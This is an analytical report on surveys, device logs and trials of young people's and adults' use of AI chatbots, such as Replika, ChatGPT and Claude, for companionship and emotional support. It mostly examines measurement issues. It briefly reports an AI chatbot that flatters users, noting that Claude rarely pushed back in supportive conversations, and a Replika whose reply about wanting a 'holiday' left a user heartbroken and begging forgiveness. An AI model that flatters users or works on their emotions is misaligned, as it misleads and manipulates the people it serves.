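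The two surveys agree much more closely on particular uses. Both report 12% for emotional support. Pew's figures for casual conversation and emotional support add up to 28%, so at most 28% of teenagers had used chatbots for either. That is not far below Robb and Mann's 33% for five social uses. I therefore think 12% is a better estimate than 72% of how many US teenagers had turned to AI for emotional support by 2025. Few seem to have been looking for company in particular, since fewer than 10% of Robb and Mann's companion users, or under 7% of all teenagers, gave feeling less lonely as a reason.

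The 2026 census found much more use of AI for personal matters than Pew did, and this gap is harder to explain. In the census, 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. This works out at about 38% of all US teenagers aged 13 to 17, three times Pew's 12%. Both organisations recruited teenagers through their parents, so the gap is unlikely to come from teenagers hiding such use from a parent in only one survey.

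The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to answer an annoyed friend has discussed a personal problem, but might not say they had sought emotional support. The census also used a "how often" question, which implies that some use is normal and makes it easy to choose a low frequency instead of "never". Among AI users, 37% had discussed feelings or problems, but 14% did so less than once a month and only 13% did so at least weekly. This last group was 11% of everyone aged 9 to 17. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real growth in use, since the census took place about six months after Pew's survey.

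The Digital Wellness Lab's figure, by contrast, is surprisingly high. It implies that about 20% of US teenagers frequently use chatbots for company, which is more than the 16% who told Pew they had ever had a casual conversation with one. The lab's sample does not seem to contain too many heavy users, since 36% of its US chatbot users used them daily, compared with nearly half in Pew's survey (about 30% of all teenagers, divided by the 64% who use chatbots). The lab's respondents may have been more inclined to say yes, or may have taken "socialize" to include any friendly exchange.

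Having an AI companion is also different from having used AI as one. Gault describes Gallup's 33% both ways, but a 16-year-old who once asked a chatbot to keep them company while waiting for a bus has used AI as a companion without having one the way people have a friend. Gallup's figure is much higher than Pew's 7% of US adults under 30 who use chatbots for companionship. Differences in age, country and wording could account for part of the gap.

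### What young people want from AI

Entertainment and curiosity were the main reasons for using AI companions in Robb and Mann's survey. Users could choose up to three reasons.

| Reason | Share of companion users |
|---|---|
| It's entertaining | 30% |
| Curiosity about the technology | 28% |
| It gives advice | 18% |
| It is always available to talk | 17% |
| It doesn't judge | 14% |
| They can say things they wouldn't tell friends or family | 12% |

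The last three are much the same reasons adults gave in the Elon survey and in Anthropic's interviews. They matter to a smaller share of teenagers, partly because Robb and Mann's definition included so many casual users.

Most teenagers did not find AI companions as satisfying to talk to as friends. Of all 1,060 respondents, 67% called the conversations less satisfying, 21% about the same and 10% more satisfying. However, the survey asked everyone, including the 28% who had never used a companion. If all of these people said "less satisfying", then

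users who said "less satisfying": (67 − 28) / 72 = 54%

users who said "the same" or "more satisfying": 31 / 72 = 43%

The true shares among users could be anywhere between these and the published ones. Teenagers who have tried talking to AI may therefore rate it more favorably compared with talking to friends than the 67% suggests.

Young people can enjoy talking to AI and still prefer to discuss personal matters with people. In the 2026 census, 56% of those aged 9 to 17 said they would go first to a trusted adult to discuss their feelings or problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. For help with schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first. Among those who rated their happiness with their lives at 6 or less out of 10, 16% would go first to a chatbot about their feelings or problems, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

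A third of Robb and Mann's companion users had chosen AI over a real person for something important or serious, though only 4% did so frequently. Many young people seem to ask people as well as AI. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, 72% of the US teenagers who had sought a chatbot's advice on a personal topic had also asked a parent about it. Some had few people to ask. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy said, "My parents work a lot and I don't have friends". A 13-year-old American girl called AI her best friend, mother, sister, father, brother, partner and teacher.

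US boys reported more social use than girls in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey. Among chatbot users, 39% of boys and 24% of girls frequently used chatbots to socialise, and 46% of boys and 33% of girls agreed that a chatbot can be a friend. In Robb and Mann's survey of teenagers, however, slightly more girls than boys said they had ever used AI companions (75% versus 69%). Both findings can be true if more girls have tried companions but boys use them more often. Boys in Robb and Mann's survey were more likely than girls to say they used companions because it was entertaining (37% versus 24%).

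### What worries them

Teenagers are fairly hopeful about AI in their own lives. McClain and colleagues found that 36% expected it to affect them positively over the next 20 years and 15% negatively. The teenagers were more evenly split on AI's effect on society, with 31% expecting a positive effect and 26% a negative one. When Pew asked adults under 30 a few months later, 37% expected AI to affect them personally in a negative way.

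Pew asked the 26% to explain in their own words, and 34% of them mentioned over-reliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity. A quarter mentioned jobs, and about one in ten mentioned misinformation. One girl wrote, "It destroys young people's minds and brains." These answers come from a minority, and the question was about society, so they don't show what teenagers think could go wrong when someone confides in a chatbot.

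In a Digital Wellness Lab survey, 40% of US chatbot users agreed that chatbots make them lazier, and 32% agreed that they use chatbots too much. Asked about harm to society, more than half of US teenagers said they were very or extremely concerned about harmful uses such as deepfakes and scams, and 52% said the same about jobs. The share of US teenagers who found chatbots "creepy" or said chatbots "freak [them] out" fell from 35% in the lab's 2024 survey to 29% in this one, possibly because teenagers had become more familiar with them.

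Bad experiences are fairly common, but their reported frequency depends on how the question is worded. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable at least once with something a companion said or did. In the 2026 census, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". A reply can make someone uncomfortable without being unsuitable for their age, and companion apps may produce more of both kinds of reply than general-purpose chatbots do.

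Young people may also miss some risks. In the census, 71% knew that a chatbot might use what they tell it to train or improve AI. But 42% believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, which is wrong according to the survey's answer key, and another 23% did not know. Half of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey had little or no trust in AI companions' information or advice. Among those aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted it quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

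### How hard it would be to stop

The 2026 census asked AI users how difficult they would find a month without AI. Overall, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard. The share was 42% among daily users, 18% among weekly users and about 5% among those who used AI less often. Since 24% of those aged 9 to 17 use AI daily,

daily users who would find it hard to stop: 0.24 × 0.42 = 10% of the age group

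Only 11% of daily users said it would be very hard, which is under 3% of the age group.

These answers, which Common Sense Media counts as a sign of dependency, are weak evidence of attachment to an AI companion because the question covered every kind of AI, including search summaries and writing assistants. A student who uses AI for homework every day could find a month without it hard, just as they would a month without a calculator. Among respondents who used AI for schoolwork daily, 28% said they found it difficult to start or finish homework without AI.

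On an item closer to emotional attachment, 11% of all AI users in the census and 19% of daily users agreed that they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. Agreement was 25% among those who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI and 3% among those who never had. It was also higher among young people who found it very or pretty hard to make friends (22%) than among those who did not find it hard at all (8%).

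Bickham and colleagues found much stronger signs of attachment among daily users.

| Agreement among US chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | Daily users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| They think of the chatbot as a real person | 46% | 18% |
| They have developed a close relationship with it | 49% | 17% |
| Interacting with it is easier or more comfortable than with a real person | 65% | 36% |
| Interacting with it helps them feel less lonely | 57% | 27% |
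| They feel the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions | 49% | 18% |

I doubt that the first row should be taken literally. If 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, 36% of those use them daily and 46% of daily users think of their chatbot as a real person, then about 11% of all US teenagers are daily users who think this (0.64 × 0.36 × 0.46). That is nearly as many as have ever used a chatbot for emotional support, according to Pew, and about twice the 5% in the census who would turn first to a chatbot about their feelings. All five items ask for agreement, so a tendency to agree with any statement (acquiescence) would raise every figure. Some respondents may also have meant only that they talk to the chatbot as they would to a person. The difference between daily and less frequent users is more credible than the percentages themselves, although people who agree with everything may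 also overstate how often they use chatbots.

### What parents know

Pew surveyed teenagers and their parents and found that parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. So at least 13% of teenagers must use chatbots without their parent having said so, which is about one in five of those who use them (13/64). The number is higher if some parents wrongly believe that their child uses chatbots.

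Parents may know that their child uses ChatGPT but not what for. In a 2026 *JAMA Pediatrics* study of people aged 12 to 21 who had used AI for mental health advice, most had told no one about it. If parents see only the homework use, their survey answers will be a poor guide to their children's emotional use of AI.

Many young people don't tell adults about bad experiences. Of the chatbot users in the 2026 census who had seen something unsuitable, 53% did not tell a trusted adult the last time it happened, 33% did and 14% preferred not to say.

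In the census, 56% of those aged 9 to 17 said a parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. Even among daily users, 34% said no parent had. These figures come from the children, who may have forgotten a conversation or not recognised it as being about safety.

Common Sense Media asked young people what people their age know about AI that adults may not. The most common specific subject, mentioned by 21%, was using AI for schoolwork, including cheating. No more than 2% mentioned companionship, emotional support or personal advice. One of them wrote, "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever." Respondents had to think of the subject themselves and may not have wanted to bring it up, so the low figure does not mean that adults are well informed about such use.

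### Differences between countries

American results do not generalize well to other countries. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, teenagers' use and opinions varied widely, even among those who had used a chatbot.

| Chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | United States | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots daily | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| Frequently socialise with them | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| Frequently express thoughts and feelings to them | 30% | 34% | 13% |
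| Agree that chatbots can serve as a friend | 38% | 48% | 21% |
| Agree that chatbots help them build social skills | 37% | 62% | 32% |
| Think AI has a positive impact on young people | 43% | 68% | 39% |

Brazilian teenagers were far more positive than American teenagers about AI's effect on young people, but only slightly more likely to socialise with chatbots frequently. French teenagers had a similar opinion to Americans, but were less than half as likely to socialise with chatbots frequently. A country's general enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor predictor of how many of its teenagers use it for company.

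Gallup's survey covers more countries. Its sample was 15,925, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Gault reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, as did around 35% in Japan and Italy, but only 20% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The US figure is lower than Pew's three in ten US teenagers, probably because Gallup's question or sample differed from Pew's.

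Those who used AI as a companion also rated the quality of the relationship. Almost half of those in Australia rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. Each country had about 1,000 respondents, and perhaps a third of them rated an AI companion, so the margin of error for each country would be around 5 points before weighting. The difference between Australia and Poland is much too large to be chance.

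The difference between countries could still have several causes. People in some countries use the top of a rating scale more readily than others, whatever they are rating. Translation could change what "high quality" suggests, and a chatbot may work better in English than in Polish. Gallup's researchers also warn against comparing these ratings closely with those of human friendships, because young people may expect different things from an AI companion than from a friend. For example, someone might rate an AI companion highly because it always answers promptly, but give a friend a medium rating for forgetting a birthday.

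### Why the link with loneliness does not show cause

Young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness in Gallup's survey. The 2026 census found a similar pattern for AI use of any kind. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Happiness scores averaged 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among those who never used AI.

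There are at least three possible explanations:

- Loneliness may lead young people to use AI.
- Using AI may make them lonelier, for instance by taking up time they would have spent with friends.
- Something else may cause both. Older teenagers use AI more than younger children do, for example, and could also be lonelier. The census comparison does not adjust for age.

Each of these explanations would produce the same pattern in a survey that questions people once. Gallup acknowledges that its findings "cannot determine whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely", and Common Sense Media makes the same point about its census.

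There is some evidence for the first explanation. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so many young people evidently turn to their phones at those times, and chatbots are available there too. In the census, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. But neither result rules out that using AI then makes lonely people lonelier.

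The link is also weaker than it may sound. The census figures imply that about 46% of AI users feel lonely at least some of the time. So among all AI users,

lonely and discuss feelings or problems with AI: 0.46 × 0.45 = 21%

hardly ever lonely and discuss them with AI: 0.54 × 0.31 = 17%

Nearly half of the young people who talk to AI about their feelings or problems are therefore hardly ever lonely.

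Most young people who use AI for company also have friends. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who had. At least 79% of those who used AI for company therefore had a strong in-person friendship. This does not show that AI leaves those friendships unharmed, since even a strong friendship can get less time than it used to.

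## How users and non-users of companion chatbots differ in their views

Most of Pew's respondents who think chatbots hurt lonely people do not use one for emotional support. People who regularly use a companion app usually describe it much more favourably. We can't tell from this contrast whether the apps are good for people, because regular users chose to start and keep using them. Their good opinion may be a result of using the app, a reason for using it, or both.

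### Replika users and non-users in 2023

Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as social companions*, compared 82 regular Replika users with 135 non-users. They recruited the users through Replika's forum on Reddit and the non-users, who lived in the US or UK, through Prolific. Users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected three parts of their lives, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). Non-users read a description of the app, imagined having such a relationship and rated the effects they thought it would have.

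| Effect on | Users | Non-users | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 | 1.42 | 0.98 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within each group. The values above are approximate and come from the study's t statistics, for example

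d ≈ t × √(1/82 + 1/135) = 6.734 × 0.14 = 0.94

By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

Users reported a moderate benefit from their relationships with companion chatbots, while non-users on average expected little effect either way. Non-users' average ratings were all within 0.2 points of 4 (neutral), which was also their most common answer to each question. On self-esteem they leaned slightly towards "helpful". The statement in the study's abstract that non-users viewed these relationships as harmful is therefore too strong.

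The two groups also answered different questions, since users described a real experience and non-users had to imagine one. But three other questions were hypothetical for everyone. Users were fairly comfortable with the idea of Replika having real emotions (5.46 out of 7) and thought it would be good if it became a living being (5.69). Non-users averaged 3.05 and 2.78. These gaps are wider than those in the table, so the difference between real and imagined experience can't fully explain why the groups differ. Users were less enthusiastic about depending on Replika a lot, rating it close to neutral at 3.91, compared with 2.29 for non-users.

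When people wrote about chatbot relationships in their own words, 82% of users mentioned only positive effects and 5% only negative ones. Among non-users, 25% mentioned only positive effects and 30.5% only negative ones. Some of the negative comments were about the users rather than the app. One non-user thought such relationships were "for people with few social skills who cannot make real friends".

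### The link with human likeness

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike rated its social effects more favourably, with a correlation of 0.52 among users and 0.50 among non-users. They had considered that people might instead find a chatbot more threatening the more human it seemed. Seeing Replika as conscious also correlated with favourable ratings, but less strongly (0.44 among users and 0.28 among non-users).

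Users saw Replika as more humanlike than non-users did (4.33 versus 2.99 out of 7), which could account for part of the gap in their opinions. Each extra point of human likeness went with a rating of its social effects about 0.46 points higher, so the expected difference is

0.46 × (4.33 − 2.99) = 0.62 points

The actual gap, averaged over the three ratings, was 1.25 points, so perceived human likeness is associated with about half of it. Months of comforting conversations may well lead someone to see a chatbot as more human, so the benefit could come before the perception. But non-users showed nearly the same link between the two without any such experience, so long use can't be the only source of the link.

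In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks and found no overall difference between the groups in social health or relationships. As in their earlier work, people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped them more, but they did no better on a separate questionnaire about their social health. Seeing a chatbot as humanlike may make people think it has helped them without improving their social health much.

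### What heavy users do with ChatGPT and Replika

Users' views also differ by product. Manoli and colleagues surveyed only heavy users, 202 in total, and found that opinions varied between ChatGPT and Replika users. In their ranking of sixteen roles, 16 is the most important and 8.5 is the midpoint.

| Role of the chatbot | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
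| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT users ranked "therapist" near the middle of a list of roles, ahead of "friend". The ranking shows only the order of the roles, not how often people use ChatGPT for each one. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night and someone who does so twice a year could both rank "assistant" first and "therapist" eighth.

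The 30 interviews show in more detail how people combine practical and emotional uses. Of the 15 ChatGPT users, 13 mainly used it to get things done, but about a third also used it for emotional support. One man began by asking it medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it. Of the 15 Replika users, 14 mainly wanted company, and about half also used it for practical tasks such as improving their language skills. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and talked to the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

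### What heavy users think their chatbots are like

The two groups disagreed most about whether their chatbot has an inner life and how they feel about it. The scales in this table differ in length, so Cohen's d is the best way to compare rows.

| Rating of one's own chatbot | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love for it | 2.44 | 6.61 | 1.31 |
| Trust in it as a confidant | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20 |
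| Has a mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | 1.19 |
| Is sentient (can feel happiness or suffering) | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| Is a person | 2.30 | 3.53 | 0.62 |
| Has a sense of right and wrong | 4.77 | 5.04 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Trust in its performance | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Replika users rated their chatbot more highly in some respects, but they trusted its advice on matters such as work no more than ChatGPT users trusted ChatGPT's. They were much more willing to call it sentient than to call it a person. In the interviews, about half thought its human qualities were genuine and the rest were torn. One man who described himself as married to his Replika said he was "not ready" to believe that it really had thoughts and emotions.

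One ChatGPT user also had mixed feelings, doubting that ChatGPT was alive but saying he would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

### What heavy users want and what makes them uncomfortable

Besides patience and constant availability, users valued control that they would not have over a friend. They could change the subject abruptly without giving offence, or switch the chatbot off. One woman asked her Replika whether it should tell her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged its forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory.

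The same control worried some users. A 71-year-old man who used Replika as a kind of diary thought such relationships were dangerous because they involve no negotiation, and people grow less without it. Three users disliked how men in online Replika communities talk about their female characters, and feared the habit would carry over to real women.

Other discomforts were more personal:

- **Shame:** one man would not tell his family or friends about his Replika because they would think he was crazy.
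- **Dependence:** a woman who had started using ChatGPT for academic work came to rely on it for everything and felt lazy. She now keeps an eye on how her young son uses it.
- **Disturbing replies:** three Replika users had upsetting experiences during role-play. One had nightmares for days after the chatbot described sexualised violence.
- **No physical presence:** the man who felt married to his Replika took it for walks in the park on his phone, but missed holding hands.

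Nearly all of the 15 Replika users would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, though many rejected the idea that they had to choose. All of them said Replika had helped their mental health, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because only heavy users who had stayed with the app for at least a month could take part.

### How many people think ChatGPT may be conscious

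Surveys of the wider public have asked about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. For a paper published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two thirds gave it at least some chance of being conscious, and people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to do so. The student newspaper Imprint reported in *Tool or conscious entity?* that the researchers had expected frequent users to be more sceptical.

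Accounts of the survey made the belief sound firmer than it was, since the two thirds included anyone who chose 2 or more out of 100. The university announced that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* attributed the belief to ChatGPT users, although the survey sampled US adults.

People's belief that ChatGPT is conscious is usually weak. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated an earlier survey question with 410 US adults in July and August 2024. They found that 57% gave ChatGPT some chance of being conscious, but the median rating was 6 out of 100. On average, people rated its capacity for mental abilities such as planning and reasoning at 59, and for feelings such as happiness and fear at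 12.

The share who ruled out consciousness altogether rose from 33% to 43% in 13 months. That is more than the combined margin of error of about 7 points, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people became more sceptical. The second study included a quiz and dropped 82 people who failed its attention checks. Careless respondents who click anywhere on a 100-point scale will nearly always land above 1. If all 82 had done so, keeping them would have given

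175 / (410 + 82) = 36% ruling out consciousness

which is close to the earlier 33%. The first survey had no such quiz, so stricter screening could explain much of the rise.

It is also unclear whether using chatbots makes people think the chatbots are conscious. Colombatto said of the first survey that "a conversation alone" can lead us to think that an agent has a mind, but people who already suspect this may talk to it more. Manoli and colleagues surveyed heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT. Among the Replika users, 27.7% thought that some existing AI is sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users, a third of whom thought that AI would never be sentient. These results suggest that the amount of use matters less than the product or the people who choose it.

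More than half of each group expected AI to become sentient, with a median forecast of ten years. The wider public seems to consider this possible but less likely than not. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were 25% to 30%.

Thinking that ChatGPT may be conscious does not seem to make people more likely to follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues gave people a quiz and let them change their answers after seeing advice they thought came from ChatGPT. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take the advice. People who thought it was more intelligent were more likely to take it.

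### Why users have a better opinion than non-users

At least four things could explain why users of companion chatbots think better of them than non-users do. They can all be true at once, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| People who like the idea become users | Opinions held before the first conversation predict who starts, and change little afterwards |
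| Use improves people's opinion | The same people grow more favourable after starting, even if someone else assigned them a chatbot |
| Dissatisfied users leave before a survey reaches them | Former users are less favourable than current ones, and were so before they left |
| Users justify their choice | Opinions rise once people commit themselves, for example by paying, but not among people who were assigned a chatbot |

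Some evidence suggests that companion chatbot users differed from non-users before they started using one. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users were more inclined than ChatGPT users to see human traits in machines generally and to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit, outlooks that may predate their chatbot use. But in both groups, people's views of their own chatbot were closely related to their views of AI in general, and the researchers accept that they cannot tell which shaped the other.

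People may also become users because they have more to gain. Many of the Replika users surveyed in 2023 had turned to it after a bereavement, a traumatic relationship or a long period without much human contact. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that non-users may have more friendships for a chatbot to take time away from. If so, both groups could be right about their own lives without disagreeing about the product. Elon's results fit this explanation, since respondents with few close relationships were the most likely to consider AI a friend.

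The evidence that use itself improves opinions is weaker. In the 2023 survey, people who had used Replika for longer reported somewhat more benefit, and length of use accounted for 9% of the variation. This could be because people came to like Replika more as they used it, or because those who disliked it left early and only satisfied users remained after two years. The later trial found no overall benefit after three weeks, though attachment could take longer to develop.

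Departures alone could produce a gap as large as the one between users and non-users. Suppose that 100 people try a companion app, and that 30 of them would rate its effect on their lives at 6 out of 7, 40 at 4 and 30 at 2. Then all of the dissatisfied people leave, along with half of the neutral ones:

average of everyone who tried it: (30 × 6 + 40 × 4 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 4.0

average of those who stayed: (30 × 6 + 20 × 4) / 50 = 5.2

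The real averages were 3.9 for non-users and 5.2 for users. In this example nobody's opinion changes, and the people who try the app are no keener on it than anyone else. The example also matches the survey's finding that almost no users gave a rating below neutral.

A companion app could realistically lose half of the people who try it. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults on Prolific in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. Of these, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and 44% used one at least weekly. The 20.2% is probably too high for the UK as a whole, because 93% of the sample had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study that the report cites. The 44% figure implies that a survey of weekly users would miss more than half of those who had tried a companion, though some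 of the people missed may have only just started and others may be content with an occasional chat.

Guingrich and Graziano point out that some people may stop using a companion chatbot because it helped them enough to rebuild their human relationships. A survey of current users would miss these people, as well as those who left dissatisfied, and could understate the benefit. Others may leave because the product changes. In 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic content after action by the Italian authorities, and some users felt as if they had been through a breakup. Anyone who gave up on Replika then would be missing from later surveys of its regular users.

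How the studies recruited people probably makes the remaining users look even happier. Both looked for Replika users in online groups devoted to the app, where enthusiasts are more likely to gather than casual users. The 2023 study compared its users with non-users from a paid survey platform. Nearly 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users, but this difference matters less because male and female users reported similar effects.

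Users have some reason to defend their choice, since many know that other people look down on it. One respondent in the 2023 survey had bought a lifetime subscription after about three weeks, which would make it awkward to decide later that the relationship was harmful. The woman who had nightmares after her Replika's violent reply excused it by saying that Replikas do not control their programming. She may have been justifying a relationship she had invested in, or accurately describing how software works. Users do have reservations, however. They were no more than neutral about depending on Replika, and in the interviews about a third of Replika users thought that chatbots could harm society, even though all of them felt better for having one.

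## How survey answers compare with recorded use and with experiments

Surveys depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Phones and company servers can record what people do with chatbots, and a randomised trial can measure how a chatbot affects people who did not choose to use it. Records from 2024 and 2025 roughly agree with surveys on how many teenagers use chatbots. Emotional use looks far rarer in the records than in surveys, mainly because the records count messages or conversations while surveys count people.

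### What young people's phones record

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Aura, an app that parents pay for to monitor their children's devices. The records cover 6,488 US children aged 4 to 17, for an average of 141 days each, between September 2024 and April 2025. Aura logged when a child was typing in an app and, for ChatGPT only, also logged network traffic.

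About a third of the children (31.9%) had used a generative AI app, and 79% of those users had used ChatGPT. The times in the table are for users only.

| Age | Children | Used a generative AI app | Mean minutes a day | Median minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 215 | 5.6% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 8–9 | 522 | 9.4% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20.5% | 2.50 | 0.14 |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42.0% | 2.45 | 0.17 |
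| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50.4% | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| All | 6,488 | 31.9% | 2.37 | 0.18 |

Use was very uneven. Over 141 days, the overall median was about 25 minutes of total use, and the mean was five and a half hours. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. Children aged 10 to 12 had the highest mean but a lower median than teenagers, so a few heavy users must account for much of that age group's use.

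People could have used the apps often despite these low times, which include typing but not reading. Someone who types one short question a day and spends two minutes reading the answer could register as little as 15 seconds, and the median user aged 15 to 17 registered 17 seconds. The records are therefore compatible with Pew's finding that about three in ten teenagers use chatbots daily.

Aura could not record children's use of chatbots in a web browser or by voice. Maheux and colleagues counted only apps whose main purpose is generative AI, which leaves out assistants built into messaging or social apps. They suggest that young people may do more of their homework in browsers and look for company more in phone apps. If so, the records undercount overall use but overstate the share that is social.

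Families who buy a monitoring app probably watch their children more closely than others do, and may be wealthier. Some use the app to restrict what a child can open, and a child who knows about the monitoring may use another device. The researchers could not weight the sample to correct for any of this, because they knew little about the children beyond their year of birth. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, which profits from parents' worries, though the low averages do little to help sell its product.

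Teenagers' recorded use of AI is close to what they report in surveys. In the records, 45% of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI app, while 51% of people aged 13 to 18 reported using AI in an earlier national poll that Maheux and colleagues cite. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two sources count different things and cover different groups, but it doesn't suggest that teenagers greatly misreport whether they use AI.

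The records are harder to square with the claim that 72% of US teenagers have used AI companions. Seven of the 17 most used apps are marketed for companionship, led by PolyBuzz with 172 users and Character.AI with 128. The seven had 423 users between them, counting anyone who used two apps twice. Even if there were no such overlap and every user was a teenager,

teenagers who used one of the seven apps: 423 / (2,139 + 1,246) = 12.5% at most

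Robb and Mann's definition also included using ChatGPT as a companion, and Aura's records can't show what anyone said to ChatGPT. But unless young people in monitored families are very unusual, most of the 72% cannot have been using companion apps on their phones.

### What people write to ChatGPT and Claude

Researchers need the conversations themselves to find out what people use chatbots for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort messages by topic so that no person had to read them. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, they drew 1.58 million messages at random from adults with consumer accounts, covering May 2024 to July 2025. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to a United Nations University summary, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection,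 and 0.4% were for games and role-play.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorted messages by what the user was doing. It classed 49% as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11%, a larger share than the 1.9%, as "expressing", which usually meant personal reflection, exploration or play. The two sets of categories divide the messages differently, and neither shows how upset a user is. Someone who writes "How do I tell my sister I'm not coming?" is asking for practical guidance, but may be just as upset as someone who writes "I had an awful day", which is expressing. The 1.9% is therefore better read as the share of messages that are plainly about personal matters than as the share with emotional weight for the user. ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% would be about 48 million.

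Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a similar analysis of about 4.5 million conversations, of which 2.9% were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which someone wanted advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. This fairly broad category included coaching on job-search strategy, and some of the counselling conversations came from professionals who wanted help with clinical paperwork. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

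Other choices lowered the figure. Anthropic first removed conversations in which people had Claude write stories or other content, and it dropped role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. Romantic and sexual role-play came to less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. Neither company's logs cover Replika or Character.AI, where such conversations are presumably much more common.

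Most respondents to the Elon survey said they felt better after using AI. In the Claude study, people's language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of affective conversations. But as Anthropic acknowledges, someone who opens with a problem and then discusses possible solutions will sound more positive whether or not they feel better. Survey respondents also complain that AI agrees too much. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, which is consistent with that complaint, but the study did not estimate how often a good adviser would have objected.

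Both companies analysed their own products and have reason to prefer low figures for emotional dependence. Anthropic's human checkers also found some conversations hard to classify. Anthropic has since run a pilot that gave outside researchers access to aggregate data on how people use Claude, which could make independent checks easier.

### Why a share of people differs from a share of messages

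Pew found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, five times the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection. Both figures can be right. The 10% of adults are about 20% of chatbot users. Suppose that each of them gives a tenth of their messages to emotional matters, and that all users write equally often. Then

emotional share of all messages: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

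The general rule has a third factor, because people who seek support may write more or less than others:

share of messages = share of users who seek support × share of their messages that are emotional × their messages per person relative to the average user

If the same 20% of users wrote twice as much as average, their messages seeking support would make up 4% of all messages. The share would be 2% again if only 2% of users sought support, but did so in half of their messages and wrote twice as much as average (0.02 × 0.5 × 2 = 2%). A 2% share could therefore mean that a fifth of users occasionally mention a personal problem, or that one user in fifty does so in half of their messages. Anyone worried about dependence would want to know which is closer to the truth, but the share of messages alone can't show this.

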